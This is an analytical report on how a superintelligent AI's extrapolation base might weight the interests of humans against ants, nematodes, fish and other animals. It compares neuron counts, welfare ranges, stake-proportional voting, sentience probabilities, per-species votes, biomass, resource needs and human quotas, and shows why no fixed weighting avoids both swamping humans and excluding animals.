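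Counting only the neurons in the cerebral cortex would give elephants less weight than humans. Elephants have 5.6 billion cortical neurons, against about 16 billion in humans, so each would get about a third of a vote at an exponent of 1. But *A Regional Dopamine-Serotonin Control Model of Conscious State* (2025) cites an estimate of 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, which would give each whale 2.3 votes at an exponent of 1 and nearly three at 1.27. The counts come from different methods and samples, so the whale's lead may shrink with better data. For now, a designer who wants every human to have more weight than every whale needs a reason other than cortical neuron counts.

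Insects have no cerebral cortex, so a rule that counted only cortical neurons would exclude them. The designer could instead count neurons in the nearest equivalent, the mushroom bodies that insects use for learning and memory. A fruit fly has only about 2,500 neurons there and would lose more than nine tenths of its weight. A honeybee has about 170,000 and would keep nearly the same weight, because that is nearly the same fraction of the human cortical count as its whole brain is of a whole human brain. Elephants would lose most of their weight under this change, while ants would keep about as much as before if they resemble bees in this respect.

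## Should a being's influence depend on its capacities at all?

The best reason for giving an ant a smaller vote than a human is that the ant usually has less to gain or lose. But that changes from one decision to the next, so a fixed weight based on neurons or welfare range is at best a rough substitute. People also defend larger votes for humans by arguing that humans have better judgment, or that a human's welfare matters more than the same amount of an animal's. Extrapolation removes most differences in judgment, and philosophers disagree about whose welfare matters more. On any of these grounds, ants together could still outweigh humans unless the designers chose the weights to prevent it.

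### Votes for better judgment

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nearly everyone should have a vote and the better educated should have several. Until there was a reliable system of examinations, he would have used occupation as a rough test of intelligence, with a foreman getting more votes than a labourer. He would have accepted wealth as a test only as a temporary measure.

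An ant would fail any such test. Mill still wanted less educated people to have some vote, because he thought people rightly feel insulted at "being made a nobody", though only a fool would resent a wiser person having more say. But an ant can't feel insulted, so this argument gives no reason to let it have even a small vote.

A better reason is that the ant may have interests that others would overlook. Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, reads Mill as saying that votes serve both to communicate the voter's own interests and to advance a view of the common good. An ant has no view of the common good, but its lack of education seems a poor reason to ignore its interest in its nest.

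Mill also held that extra votes must never let the educated outweigh everyone else combined, because they might then pass laws for their own benefit. In a base of humans and animals, this limit would hold humans to at most half the total weight. Humans would reach half at a neuron exponent of about 1.35, a figure that depends on how many worms there are. Mill, too, was concerned about numbers, since he wanted plural votes to offset the size of the least educated class.

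In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, the philosopher David Estlund leaves open whether the educated are wiser, but denies that being wiser could justify giving them more political authority. Knowing more about someone's interests also doesn't guarantee a desire to advance them. For example, humans know far more about hens than hens do, and have used some of that knowledge to design battery cages.

### Votes for those with most at stake

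Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to how much it could affect their interests. That is why a town's residents decide local matters, and why other people don't get to vote on where you live. Equal votes make sense in a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it.

Suppose a plan would give 60 people one unit of welfare each and take two units from each of 40 others. The plan passes by 60 to 40 if everyone has an equal vote, but fails by 80 to 60 if votes are proportional to stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that when everyone votes for their own interests, weighting votes by stakes always picks the option with the higher total welfare. The designers can also adjust the stakes so that gains to the worst off count for more.

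If influence depended on a being's stake in each decision, an ant would have a vote on whether to plough the meadow where it lives, but not on which language a school teaches in. An ant's welfare range is a poor guide to its stake in any one choice. If every ant had 0.013 of a vote on every issue, based on the Moral Weight Project's median for black soldier flies, ants would have far too much say about schools.

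On land, humans can still lose, because tiny gains to 2.4 million ants can outweigh one human's loss of everything. The rule protects a minority with large stakes only when the minority's total stake exceeds the majority's.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also favor votes in proportion to stakes, but they base this on personal autonomy, the idea that people should be at least co-authors of their own lives. An ant probably doesn't author its life in this sense, so their reasoning may not give it a vote. They reject a rival scheme in which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. In a base with animals, that scheme would especially disadvantage humans, because an ant could use all its power on food and its nest, while a human would have to spread the same amount over work, schools,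 laws and much else.

They also reject extra votes for the worst off, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow. This disagreement matters a great deal once animals are included, because if an ant's whole life contains very little welfare, every ant is worse off than almost any human, and extra votes for the worst off would increase the ants' lead.

### Does the same pain matter more in a human?

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Shelly Kagan argues that people have a higher moral status than animals, so the same pain matters more in a person than in a hen. Sebo (2019) explains one of Kagan's arguments in a review of the related book. If everyone's welfare counts equally, giving priority to the worst off would mean favoring animals over people, which Kagan finds implausible. He avoids that result by adjusting for status, for example by multiplying each individual's welfare by their status.

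The features that make a being matter, such as its capacities for welfare and for acting on goals, come in degrees. Kagan therefore expects beings that have them to a greater degree to count for more, unless something prevents it. He guesses there are about half a dozen levels of status, with persons at the top and insects and spiders at the bottom. He insists that none of this excuses how people treat animals now, which he calls a moral horror.

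He doesn't say how much less an insect's welfare would count. If it counted a tenth as much as a person's, ants would still have about 3,100 times humanity's weight, based on the flies' median welfare range. Ants and humans would have equal weight if an insect's status were about 1/31,000 of a person's.

The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects that a smaller capacity for welfare shouldn't also make each unit of welfare count for less, because that counts the same fact twice. If a hen can suffer only a tenth as much as a human, her worst pain already counts for a tenth as much, and a second reduction would make it a hundredth. With both reductions, an ant's weight would be 0.013 squared, but all ants together would still outweigh humanity by about 400 to one. Someone could avoid the double counting by basing status on agency alone, but they would then have to explain why being better at pursuing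 goals makes the same pain worse.

Sebo thinks equal welfare counts equally in every being that can feel. He considers intuitions to the contrary unreliable because people favor their own species and would have to change their lives a great deal if animals mattered more. Correcting for this bias by intuition doesn't help much, since the bias also affects how large a correction seems right.

DeGrazia and Millum, in *Moral Status*, agree that comparable interests count equally, but point out that many interests aren't comparable. A person usually loses more by dying than a cat does, because she loses projects, relationships and a future she had planned. If mosquitoes feel anything, they probably can't suffer greatly, and death may hardly harm them. So you can save a person before a mouse without believing that the person has higher moral status. This weakens the case for a hierarchy of moral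 status, since most of the intuitions that seem to support it could be about how much each being stands to lose.

Their theory protects humans differently. Persons, meaning beings with a sense of their own life story, have rights that usually prevent others from sacrificing them for a larger total benefit. An AI following this theory could count ants' interests fully and still refuse to ruin a person's life for many tiny gains to ants. But if enough is at stake to override a right, the number of ants matters again.

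### A weight for animals that may feel nothing

Moret's scheme is closest to voting by stakes. His paper argues that all sentient beings have a democratic claim to a say, because the AI could help or harm any of them. In a passage he cut from the paper and later posted online, Moret suggests how much say each should get:

weight = probability of sentience × strength of interests

The strength of an interest is how good it would be to satisfy it, or how bad it would be to frustrate it, if the being is sentient. The formula follows Sebo's expected value principle for beings that may or may not be sentient. A dust mite with a small chance of sentience would therefore get less weight than a dog, even if their interests were equally strong. Moret also wants designers to account for people's long record of denying that other beings' interests matter, which would presumably raise some of the estimates.

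Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that ants are sentient, and that if they are, their interests are as strong as humans'. Each ant then gets a hundredth of a vote. All 2×10¹⁶ ants together have 2×10¹⁴ votes, about 24,000 times as many as humanity. The chance would have to be one in 2.4 million for ants and humans to have equal votes in total.

Weaker interests would lower these totals, but the published welfare ranges already include a discount for doubt about sentience, so using them unadjusted in the formula would apply that discount twice.

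Ants are so alike that probably either nearly all of them are sentient or none are, so a 1% chance that ants are sentient doesn't mean that one ant in a hundred is. If none are, which is 99% likely on this estimate, giving ants influence would take almost all of it from humans for nobody's benefit. If all are, ignoring them would wrong 20 quadrillion beings. Multiplying their influence by the probability that they are sentient is a compromise that is badly wrong in either case.

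An AI able to model every mind in detail might work out whether ants are sentient. They would drop out of the base if they weren't, but if they were, their weight would rise a hundredfold, to 2.4 million times humanity's.

### How small a chance can an AI ignore?

A designer could tell the AI to treat very small chances of sentience as zero, much as people ignore a one-in-a-billion risk of dying on the way to the shops. Without such a rule, the most numerous organisms can dominate the base even if they are very unlikely to feel anything. Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria. If each had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being sentient, and interests as strong as a human's if it was, bacteria would have more votes than humans.

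Ignoring tiny chances of sentience would exclude bacteria and perhaps nematodes, but probably not ants. Duffy put ants' chance of sentience at 23%, which few people would call negligible. DeGrazia and Millum describe the evidence on insects as mixed. Locusts keep feeding while a predator eats them, and insects put their full weight on injured legs, but some studies have found pain behavior in certain insects. This evidence justifies doubt about insect sentience, but hardly a probability below one in a million.

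The usual objection is that any cutoff is arbitrary. Suppose the cutoff is 1%, and the AI estimates that mites and springtails have a 1.01% chance of being sentient. If their interests were as strong as humans', they would have about 12 million times as many votes as humanity, but they would have none if the estimate fell to 0.99%.

A defender of a capacity threshold could point out that voting ages are arbitrary too, since turning eighteen doesn't itself make someone fit to vote. But a seventeen-year-old only has to wait a year, and moving the voting age slightly barely changes the electorate. Nobody can estimate the capacities of mites and springtails precisely, yet a tiny difference in that estimate would decide who controlled the outcome.

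The answer also depends on how the designer groups the animals. If ten kinds of insect each have an independent 0.5% chance of being sentient, a 1% cutoff excludes all of them. Yet the chance that at least one kind is sentient is almost 5%, well above the cutoff. Because "insects" is as natural a group as "beetles", the designer needs a reason to apply the cutoff to each kind separately.

### Would humans still have equal votes?

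If ants get less weight because they have lesser capacities, the same reasoning seems to apply between people. A higher exponent gives humans more weight relative to worms, but it also makes people's votes less equal. If one adult has 10% fewer neurons than another, their vote would count about 13% less at an exponent of 1.35, where humans as a whole have half the weight, and 19% less at an exponent of 2.

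Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. It doesn't trouble him much, because the differences between people are tiny compared with those between a person and a fly. For those it does trouble, he suggests that moral rules have to suit the people who follow them. Ordinary people couldn't keep track of dozens of levels of status or reliably tell who belonged where. The best rules would therefore have only a few broad levels, with all normal adults on the same one.

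This is a reasonable answer for humans, but it works poorly for a superintelligent AI. An AI that could model everyone's mind could also measure small differences between minds and apply a formula with billions of levels. Kagan himself accepts that agents with better abilities might need more levels. If human equality rests on human limitations, it isn't clear why such an AI should respect it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey object that publicly ranking adults by moral competence would be highly controversial and would humiliate those who ranked low, and this objection would still apply. They would instead set a threshold, treating everyone above it equally and making distinctions only below it. Children would gain rights with age, and trustees would use the rest of each child's share of power on the child's behalf. Animals could be treated similarly, but the trustees would have just as many ants'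 votes to cast.

Whether ants get a vote still depends on where the threshold is set. If it is sentience, and ants are sentient, every ant gets a full vote. If it is personhood, ants have no vote, but neither do newborn babies or people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. DeGrazia and Millum also think a single line between persons and animals is unstable. If greater capacities put people above dogs, they should also put dogs above mice, and the same reasoning leads to a sliding scale on which some people rank above others.

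Kagan argues that severely impaired humans have a higher status because they could have been persons. Babies are easier to include if votes depend on stakes, because a baby can't do much yet but has a whole human life to gain or lose. But votes based on stakes wouldn't be equal among humans either. In a decision about the next fifty years, a twenty-year-old usually has more at stake than a ninety-year-old.

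### Before or after extrapolation?

An ant in an extrapolation base would vote through an enhanced model of its mind, just as a human would. If both models ended up with similar capacities, and those capacities set the weight, the ant and the human would get votes of equal weight. Humans would again have one vote in 2.4 million against ants alone, or one in 54 billion if the AI enhanced models of every animal's mind in this way.

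Which capacities should count depends on why capacity matters. If beings with better judgment should get larger votes, it makes sense to assess the enhanced model of each being, because that model's judgment is the one being used. But the AI would already have given every model the knowledge and time for reflection that Mill hoped to reward, so his reason for unequal votes would largely disappear. CEV can give infants and adults the same weight for the same reason.

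If beings with more at stake get a larger vote, the designers should consider the capacities of the actual ant rather than those of its extrapolated model. The model is only a way of finding out what the ant would want, and the outcome affects the ant, not the model. A lawyer who speaks for a child may be much cleverer than the child, but that doesn't give the child more to lose. This seems the best reason to use a being's original capacities.

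Moral status also belongs to the actual creature, but it could change if the creature did. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that becomes a person after taking a miraculous vitamin and starts to discuss its summer plans. He would give it the same status as any other person. Simulating a cleverer version of a dog wouldn't give the real dog that status, but using the simulation's advice to enhance the real dog would.

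Stakes also become harder to measure if extrapolated ants want the AI to enhance actual ants, as Moret thinks they might. An ant offered a life as rich as a human's arguably has as much at stake in that choice as a human does in her own life. Since Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options, ants could have a tiny vote on most questions and nearly a full vote each on whether to enhance them. If they won that vote, every enhanced ant would have as much at stake as a human in later decisions.

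A designer could reply that the ant wouldn't survive the change, so it has nothing to gain. Moret thinks an animal can keep its identity through enhancement if it gains new abilities gradually and keeps its old abilities, its memories and many of its desires. That is plausible for a dog that slowly becomes cleverer. But an ant has so little memory or personality to keep that the superintelligent being might be a new individual. The original ant's stake would then still be no larger than an ordinary ant's.

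## What if weight is shared out by species, resources or fixed quotas?

A designer could divide the votes equally among species, or weight animals by their mass or the resources they use, instead of comparing minds and stakes. Humans would get 2 to 3% of the total weight by biomass and roughly 2 to 10% by resource use, compared with 0.4% by neuron count. If every species had an equal vote, humans would get less than one part in six million. A designer could also reserve a share for humans, but would then have to say who counts as human and how the animals divide the rest.

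### One species, one vote

Suppose every species gets the same total weight and its members share it equally. Ants have about 15,000 named species, so they would outvote humans by about 15,000 to one. Each person would still count for about 160 ants, because the average ant species has about 160 times as many members as ours.

The human share depends mostly on the number of insect species. Chadwick (2025), in *New species are now being discovered faster than ever before, study suggests*, reports that scientists have identified about 1.1 million and that many think the true number is around 6 million. Colwell, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*, argue that 6 million is far too low. They used DNA to sort more than 1.6 million insects from 15 traps in a Costa Rican conservation area, and found 53,945 species. They estimated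 how many species the traps had missed by studying one group of parasitic wasps much more thoroughly. They then scaled up to the whole world, using the ratio of local to global species for trees and several kinds of animal. With cautious assumptions, they estimated 14 to 20 million insect species. *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* had earlier estimated only 8.7 million species of all kinds.

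If there are 20 million insect species, humans would have less than one vote in 20 million. The insects from those 15 traps would outvote humanity 53,945 to one.

Dearnaley thinks a species deserves some moral weight beyond that of its living members, partly because extinction prevents all its future members from existing. That is a good reason to prevent extinctions, but a weak reason to give each species an equal say on everything else. Only the individual members of a species have wishes, and giving each species equal weight would treat those individuals very unequally. In a species with 83 surviving members, each animal would have 100 million times as much weight as a person.

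Biologists could also change the result by splitting one species into two, which would give the same animals twice as many votes. According to Chadwick's article, researchers describe more than 10,000 new animal species a year, and genetic tools will reveal more species that look identical to known ones.

### The square root of a group's size

Assemblies of countries with different populations have a similar problem. The geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed weighting each country's vote by the square root of its population. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* explains his reasoning. If N citizens vote independently, each citizen's power over the national result is proportional to 1/√N. Giving the country a weight of √N cancels this out, so citizens of large and small countries have equal influence on the assembly. Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* uses the example of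 the European Union, where Germany has 82 million people and Malta has 400,000. Penrose's rule would give Germany about 14 times as many votes as Malta, although it has 205 times as many people.

Among the reference populations, humans would get a weight of about 91,000, wild fish 32 million, soil arthropods 3.2 billion and nematodes 21 billion. Humans would hold about 4 millionths of the total. If the AI divided the world's ice-free land in proportion to weight, each person would get an area slightly smaller than a sheet of A4 paper.

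These shares depend on how the designer draws the groups. Splitting one group into a hundred equal parts multiplies its total weight by ten, because each part has a tenth of the original weight. If every person were a separate group, while fish, soil arthropods and nematodes each counted as one group, humans would have about a quarter of the total.

A more basic difficulty is that Penrose assumed independent voters. Kirsch drops that assumption and finds that a group's fair weight is proportional to its expected margin, the average gap between the numbers of members on the winning and losing sides. When members vote independently, the gap grows with √N. When a shared belief sways groups of every size equally strongly, the gap grows with N, so fair weights are proportional to population. If shared beliefs are weaker in larger groups, the fair weight can be Nᵃ, with *a* anywhere from ½ to 1.

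Ants probably have very similar wishes, so square-root weighting suits them poorly. With 2×10¹⁶ ants, it stops being fair once their shared leanings are much stronger than about one part in 140 million. Kirsch also defines fair weights as those that bring the assembly's decision as close as possible to a direct vote by all citizens. In an extrapolation base, humans would lose that direct vote by billions to one. Square-root weighting reduces the largest groups' weight, but Penrose's argument doesn't justify this when their members agree.

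### Votes by the kilogram

Sharing out weight by biomass would give tiny animals much less influence than giving every animal one vote. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans contain 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon and all animals together about 2 billion, although their figures for separate groups add up to nearly 2.6 billion. Humans would therefore get 2 to 3% of the weight. Marine arthropods would get about 17 times as much as humans, fish 12 times as much and livestock nearly twice as much. Nematodes would get only a third as much as humans, although they would have 98% of the votes if every animal had one.

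With 2.3% of the ice-free land, humans would get an area slightly smaller than India, or about 360 square metres each. But the estimate of total animal mass could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the human share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 15%.

The main objection is that being heavy doesn't give anyone a better claim to be heard. If the rule applied to individuals, a large adult could have twice the vote of a small one. Using the average adult weight of each species, as Dearnaley suggests, would avoid this among humans. But a 100-tonne blue whale would still outvote more than a thousand people, and the world's corals, jellyfish and their relatives, which have no brains, would together outvote humanity.

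### Why resource needs might set the weights

Body mass is also a rough guide to how much food, space and energy an animal needs. Dearnaley argues that weights have to be proportional to these needs, or the AI will favor either small animals or large ones.

If an AI maximizes total weighted welfare and decides how many animals of each species will live, it gets the highest total by spending resources on the species with the highest ratio of weight to resource needs. This is because each unit of resources spent on a species yields at most *w/r*, where *w* is the weight of one animal and *r* is the resources it needs. The species with the highest ratio is the smallest if weight rises more slowly with body size than needs do, and the largest if weight rises faster.

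If weight were the square root of needs, an ant with a ten-millionth of a human's needs would count for about 1/3,200 of a person. Ten million ants could live on one person's resources and would together count for about 3,200 people, so the AI would replace the person with ants. If weight were the square of needs, those ten million ants would together count for only a ten-millionth of a person, so the AI would replace ants with humans, and humans with whales. The AI would gain nothing from either kind of replacement only if weight were directly proportional to needs.

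Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom make the same argument about artificial minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it as the mind gets larger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size produced the most.

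Moret's rule about newcomers would block these exchanges, but proportional weights would still stop the AI from putting existing ants first in a shortage.

The balance is fragile, however. If the weight for mites were 1% too high for their needs, an AI that added up welfare could raise its total by giving mites everything. Animals also need several different things. Dearnaley would estimate how much energy, space, peace and quiet, and each chemical element a typical member of a species needs, and weight each by its scarcity. Someone would have to do this for tens of millions of species, and probably again whenever the scarcities changed.

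### How much do humans use?

Energy is probably the easiest of these needs to compare. Grilo estimated the basal metabolic rate, the energy an organism uses at rest, for 17 populations. A human uses about 83 watts, so humanity uses 0.67 trillion watts. Ants use 2 trillion, mites 0.9 trillion and nematodes 0.8 trillion. All the animals on Grilo's list use about 7 trillion watts, of which humans use just under 10%. He assumed 5×10¹⁶ ants, more than twice the reference figure, and the lower number raises the human share to about 12%.

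Grilo also included trees and microbes, because he can't rule out that they feel something. Trees use 80 trillion watts, which would reduce the human share to 0.8%. Soil bacteria and similar microbes use about 900 trillion watts, which would reduce it to 0.07%. Weighting by energy needs a separate rule to exclude trees and microbes, while weighting by neurons excludes them automatically.

The list leaves out marine invertebrates other than farmed shrimps, and they would change the result a great deal. A rough figure for them can come from the formula that Grilo used for nematodes. It comes from Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues (2023), in *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components*, who collected metabolic measurements for 2,912 species:

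power in watts = 0.0104 × (grams of carbon)^0.95

Bar-On and colleagues' figures imply that the average marine arthropod contains a hundred-thousandth of a gram of carbon. The formula puts its energy use at about a fifth of a millionth of a watt, or 18 trillion watts for all 10²⁰ of them. Fish probably also use more energy than Grilo assumed. He gave every wild fish the metabolism of a bristlemouth, a tiny deep-sea fish, but the biomass figures imply that the average fish uses about 19 times as much energy.

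With both changes, the human share falls to about 2%, close to the human share of biomass, because an exponent of 0.95 makes energy use almost proportional to mass. Cold seawater would lower the animals' energy use and raise the human share somewhat. The new totals for fish and marine arthropods are at least possible, since Hoehler and colleagues estimate that all consumers in the open ocean, including microbes, use 57 trillion watts.

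The same study estimates that humanity's technology uses 18.5 trillion watts, about 17 times the energy people get from food. Counting this energy would give humans about three quarters of the total for the animals on Grilo's list, or more than a third with marine animals added. But a rule that counted actual use would let humans gain votes by burning more fuel. Dearnaley avoids this by counting needs, though someone would then have to decide how much of a modern person's consumption is a need.

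Dearnaley suggests that the best fairness argument for resource weights is that they treat species roughly equally. Ecologists have a related hypothesis, energetic equivalence, which holds that populations of large and small species use about the same amount of energy in a given area. *Linking scaling laws across eukaryotes* found broad support for it, because large animals are rarer in about the same proportion as each one uses more energy. *Detection of energetic equivalence depends on food web architecture* (Romera, Gauzens and colleagues, 2024) found that numbers and body sizes in 183 soil food webs didn't fit it. Humans are a huge exception either way. Even at 2% of the total, they would have more than 100,000 times the average species' share, so anyone who wants species to count equally has no reason to accept resource weights.

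### Leaving out animals below a line

Dearnaley also considers giving no weight to animals with fewer than about a billion synapses. Mammals, birds, most reptiles and many of the larger fish would qualify, but almost no insects would. A cutoff of ten trillion synapses would exclude almost all animals except primates, whales, dolphins and elephants, with dogs on the borderline. A designer could instead use a biological category, such as vertebrates or land vertebrates.

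A cut-off only decides which animals are included, so the human share still depends on how the rule weights them. If only vertebrates count, humans have one vote in 120,000 when all votes are equal, but about 7% of the weight when it is shared out by biomass. Leaving out fish as well would raise the biomass share to about 36%. Excluding fish would therefore help humans more than excluding any other group of vertebrates, but it is harder to justify than excluding worms or mites.

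The synapse rule might also fail to exclude ants. Dearnaley doesn't think it entirely implausible that an ant nest is a collective mind with the equivalent of ten times one ant's synapses, or about a billion. Even with one vote per nest, ants would probably outvote humans.

Animals below the line would count only to the extent that they were useful to those above it, for example as food. Dearnaley suggests that weight could instead increase gradually over a range of synapse counts, so that the line's exact position would matter less. But if this gave each ant even a thousandth of a vote, ants would outvote humans by 2,400 to one.

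### A reserved share for humans

A fixed quota is the surest way to keep humans from being outvoted. For example, humans could have half the total weight, with all other animals sharing the other half. This protects humans under weighted Nash bargaining, but if the AI added up weighted utilities instead, humans with a 49% quota could still lose all their land.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar compromise for a world shared with artificial minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. Those minds would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Humans might still find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because the artificial minds would make the world astronomically rich. Without that wealth, a small quota is much less attractive. Today, 0.01% of the Earth's ice-free land would give each person about 1.6 square metres.

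Within the animals' half, the most numerous groups would outvote the others. If every animal had an equal vote, nematodes would have about 98% of the half and all the world's fish about two millionths of it. Hens would have even less. The designer could add a quota for each kind of animal, but would then be choosing the result group by group.

The quota also needs a precise definition of "human", because a human vote would be worth 54 billion animal votes. Suppose a person uploads their mind to a computer. If the upload counts as human, the person could make copies until they held most of the human half of the vote. If it doesn't, the person loses almost their entire vote by changing what their mind runs on. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Enhanced animals raise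 a similar problem. A dog that could reason and talk like a person would seem to belong in the human half, but if the AI enhanced every ant in this way and they were all admitted, the ants would vastly outnumber the humans in that half.

People often accept that a community may favor its own members, and most states spend more on their citizens than on foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They also point out that an artificial assistant might be more involved in someone's life than a human stranger far away. The same is true of a pet dog, so social closeness doesn't separate humans from other animals, as the quota would have to.

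### Smaller populations, bigger votes

When a group's total weight is fixed, each member's vote shrinks as the group grows. If the number of fish doubled, each fish would have half as much say, although its hunger would be just as bad. Existing members would therefore gain by keeping newcomers out. If each animal had one vote instead, a group would gain influence by multiplying.

The incentives are stronger if the AI maximizes weighted welfare and controls births, as Dearnaley imagines. Let *P* be a species' population and *u* its average welfare. If every member has a weight of 1, the species contributes *P* × *u*, so the AI adds members until crowding lowers average welfare enough to cancel the gain. If the species has a fixed total weight of 1, each member's weight is 1/*P* and the species contributes *u*, whatever its population. A hundred people count for as much as ten billion equally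 happy ones. Since fewer people would have more resources each, the AI has a reason to shrink the population until extinction becomes a danger.

Dearnaley's compromise is a weight per head proportional to P⁻ᵏ, where *k* is a small fraction. The species then contributes

P × P⁻ᵏ × u = P¹⁻ᵏ × u

Suppose average welfare falls in a straight line, from 1 when the land is almost empty to 0 when the population reaches the most the land can support. The contribution is highest when the population is (1 − *k*)/(2 − *k*) of that maximum. This is half the maximum when *k* is 0, 47% when it is 0.1, a third when it is 0.5 and 9% when it is 0.9. When *k* is 1, the contribution keeps rising as the population shrinks towards zero.

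The formula would also make resource weights less fragile. If the AI reduced a species' population because its weight was slightly too low, each remaining member would gain weight, and eventually further cuts would not be worthwhile. But the designers would have to choose *k* for each species to get the population they wanted. They would also have to raise the weights if humans and animals settled other planets, or the formula would undervalue the larger populations.

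A small *k* does little to prevent swamping. With no other weighting, a *k* of 0.1 would reduce the nematodes' advantage over humans from 53 billion to one to about 4.5 billion to one. A *k* of 0.5 gives Penrose's square-root rule, and nematodes would still outweigh humans by 230,000 to one.

| Scheme | Human share of the weight | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per species | Less than 1 in 6 million, perhaps less than 1 in 20 million | Splitting a species in two doubles its votes |
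| Square root of group size | About 4 in a million | Assumes that members vote independently, and depends on how the designer draws the groups |
| Biomass | 2 to 3% | Heavier animals get more say for no moral reason |
| Resource use | About 10% on Grilo's list, about 2% with marine animals added | Small errors can favor one species over all others, and "need" is hard to define for humans |
| Vertebrates only | 1 in 120,000 with equal votes, 7% by biomass | Gives no weight to any invertebrate, even if it is sentient |
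| Fixed human quota | Whatever the designer chooses | Needs a sharp line around "human", and each animal's vote shrinks as its group grows |

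## Can any weighting avoid both swamping humans and excluding animals?

No fixed set of weights can avoid both swamping humans and excluding animals for every possible number of animals. If each animal's weight has a minimum above zero, enough animals will outweigh humans. A designer could choose weights that give humans half the influence today and leave fish, insects and worms a real share, but only by counting the animals first and setting the weights to produce that split. Other responses are to let animals outvote humans, to ignore small claims, to make influence grow more slowly than numbers, or to put humans first. Putting humans first only for necessities probably comes closest to meeting both aims, though it could leave humans with little else.

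### Why the two aims conflict

The conflict follows from four conditions that a designer might want a weighting scheme to meet. The derivation is original to this report but takes only a few lines of algebra.

- A being's weight depends only on what that being is like, and not on how many others there are.
- Influence is proportional to weight, as it is when an AI divides land by weighted Nash bargaining.
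- Humans together keep at least a share *h* of the influence.
- Each human has a weight of 1, and each animal has a weight of at least *e*, a fixed number above zero.

With *H* humans and *A* animals, the animals' total weight is at least *eA*, so the human share is at most H/(H + eA). For that to be at least *h*, the number of animals must satisfy

A ≤ H(1 − h) / (he)

For humans to keep half the influence against nematodes alone, *e* can be at most the worms' break-even weight, about 2×10⁻¹¹. If humans kept only 1%, *e* could be 99 times larger, or one vote for every 535 million worms. If the worms became ten times as numerous while the human population stayed the same, the limit would fall to a tenth of its value, so no fixed weight above zero can prevent humans from being swamped at every population size.

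### One worm's vote and all the worms' votes

Whether a weighting excludes animals is better judged by the combined influence of a group of similar animals than by the influence of one. At a weight of 2×10⁻¹¹ each, no single worm would ever change an outcome, but the world's nematodes together would have as much influence as humanity. A person in an extrapolation base of 8.3 billion equals would almost never change an outcome either, and nobody would say that standard CEV excludes her.

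Some of the capacity weights already considered pass this collective test. If weight is proportional to neuron count raised to the power of about 1.35, humans hold half the total weight, fish about 29%, nematodes 10%, mites and springtails 7%, and ants 4%. If the AI divided the world's ice-free land in these proportions, each person would get about 7,800 square metres, each ant 2.6 square centimetres, and each nematode less than a square millimetre.

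A farmed hen would have about one three-thousandth of a human vote, and all the world's hens together would have less than a thousandth of humanity's weight. If the AI divided land in proportion to weight, each hen would still get about 2.5 square metres, dozens of times the space she has in a battery cage. Even a very small weight can therefore help animals under proportional division. If the AI added up weighted utilities instead, the same weight would do hens almost no good, because people would win almost every dispute with them.

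An exponent of 1.35 is a problem because it depends on the headcount. If soil arthropods were ten times as numerous as estimated, the designer would have to raise the exponent to about 1.43 to keep humans at half. Each ant would lose nearly two thirds of its weight, even though nobody had learned anything new about what ants are like. A fixed quota for humans has the same problem, more obviously.

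Weights based on resource needs are a partial exception, because a designer could set them without knowing how many animals there are. Smaller animals get smaller weights, with no common minimum, and the planet can feed only so much animal life, so the animals' total weight is limited however small they are. But humans would get only about 2 to 10% of the influence, and it isn't clear why needing more food should give anyone a larger vote.

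### Could humans accept being outweighed?

Dropping the guarantee for humans removes the conflict. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, explains why a utilitarian might do something similar with welfare. He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose you can create either a million people with a million units of pleasure each, or two million people with 999,999 units each. Many people would choose the second. But if you keep doubling the population and taking away one unit per person, you eventually get an enormous population with more total pleasure, but whose lives are barely worth living. The "repugnant conclusion" is Parfit's name for the claim that such a population would be better than a smaller, very happy one.

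Sebo argues that if a huge population of ants would have more total pleasure than a population of humans, and you could bring about only one, utilitarianism favours the ants, other things being equal. He calls this the rebugnant conclusion, and he would rather accept it than give up utilitarianism. People can avoid it by denying that human and ant welfare are comparable, that the larger total is better, or that anyone must bring about the best outcome. But he expects the conclusion to seem wrong even if it is right, because people are self-interested and have a poor feel for large numbers.

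He also thinks utilitarians can probably put humans first for now. Nobody knows how to give insects good lives on a large scale, and humanity may have to survive if anyone is to help other beings in the far future. These reasons would be much weaker for the kind of AI that CEV assumes, which might well learn how to help insects and might not need humans to carry on the work.

Sebo rightly points out that to a few much larger beings, eight billion humans would look like the crowd in Parfit's puzzle. This is a reason to trust human intuitions less, but it isn't evidence that ants should outweigh humans. He is also discussing whom to help or create, so someone could accept his conclusion about welfare and still refuse to let ants' extrapolated wishes decide what happens to everyone.

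### The same trouble in population ethics

Parfit's puzzle arises from totalism, the view that ranks populations by their total welfare. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, asks what a totalist with limited resources should fill the world with, and uses mice as an illustration. A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. Even if each mouse enjoyed its meal only a hundredth as much as the person would, the mice together would get six times as much pleasure from the same food.

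O'Brien assumes that a mouse's welfare range is a quarter of a human's. Because a mouse lives for about two years and a human for about 80, the mouse's lifetime welfare is about 160 times lower. The totalist would still fill the world with mice and keep only enough humans to look after them.

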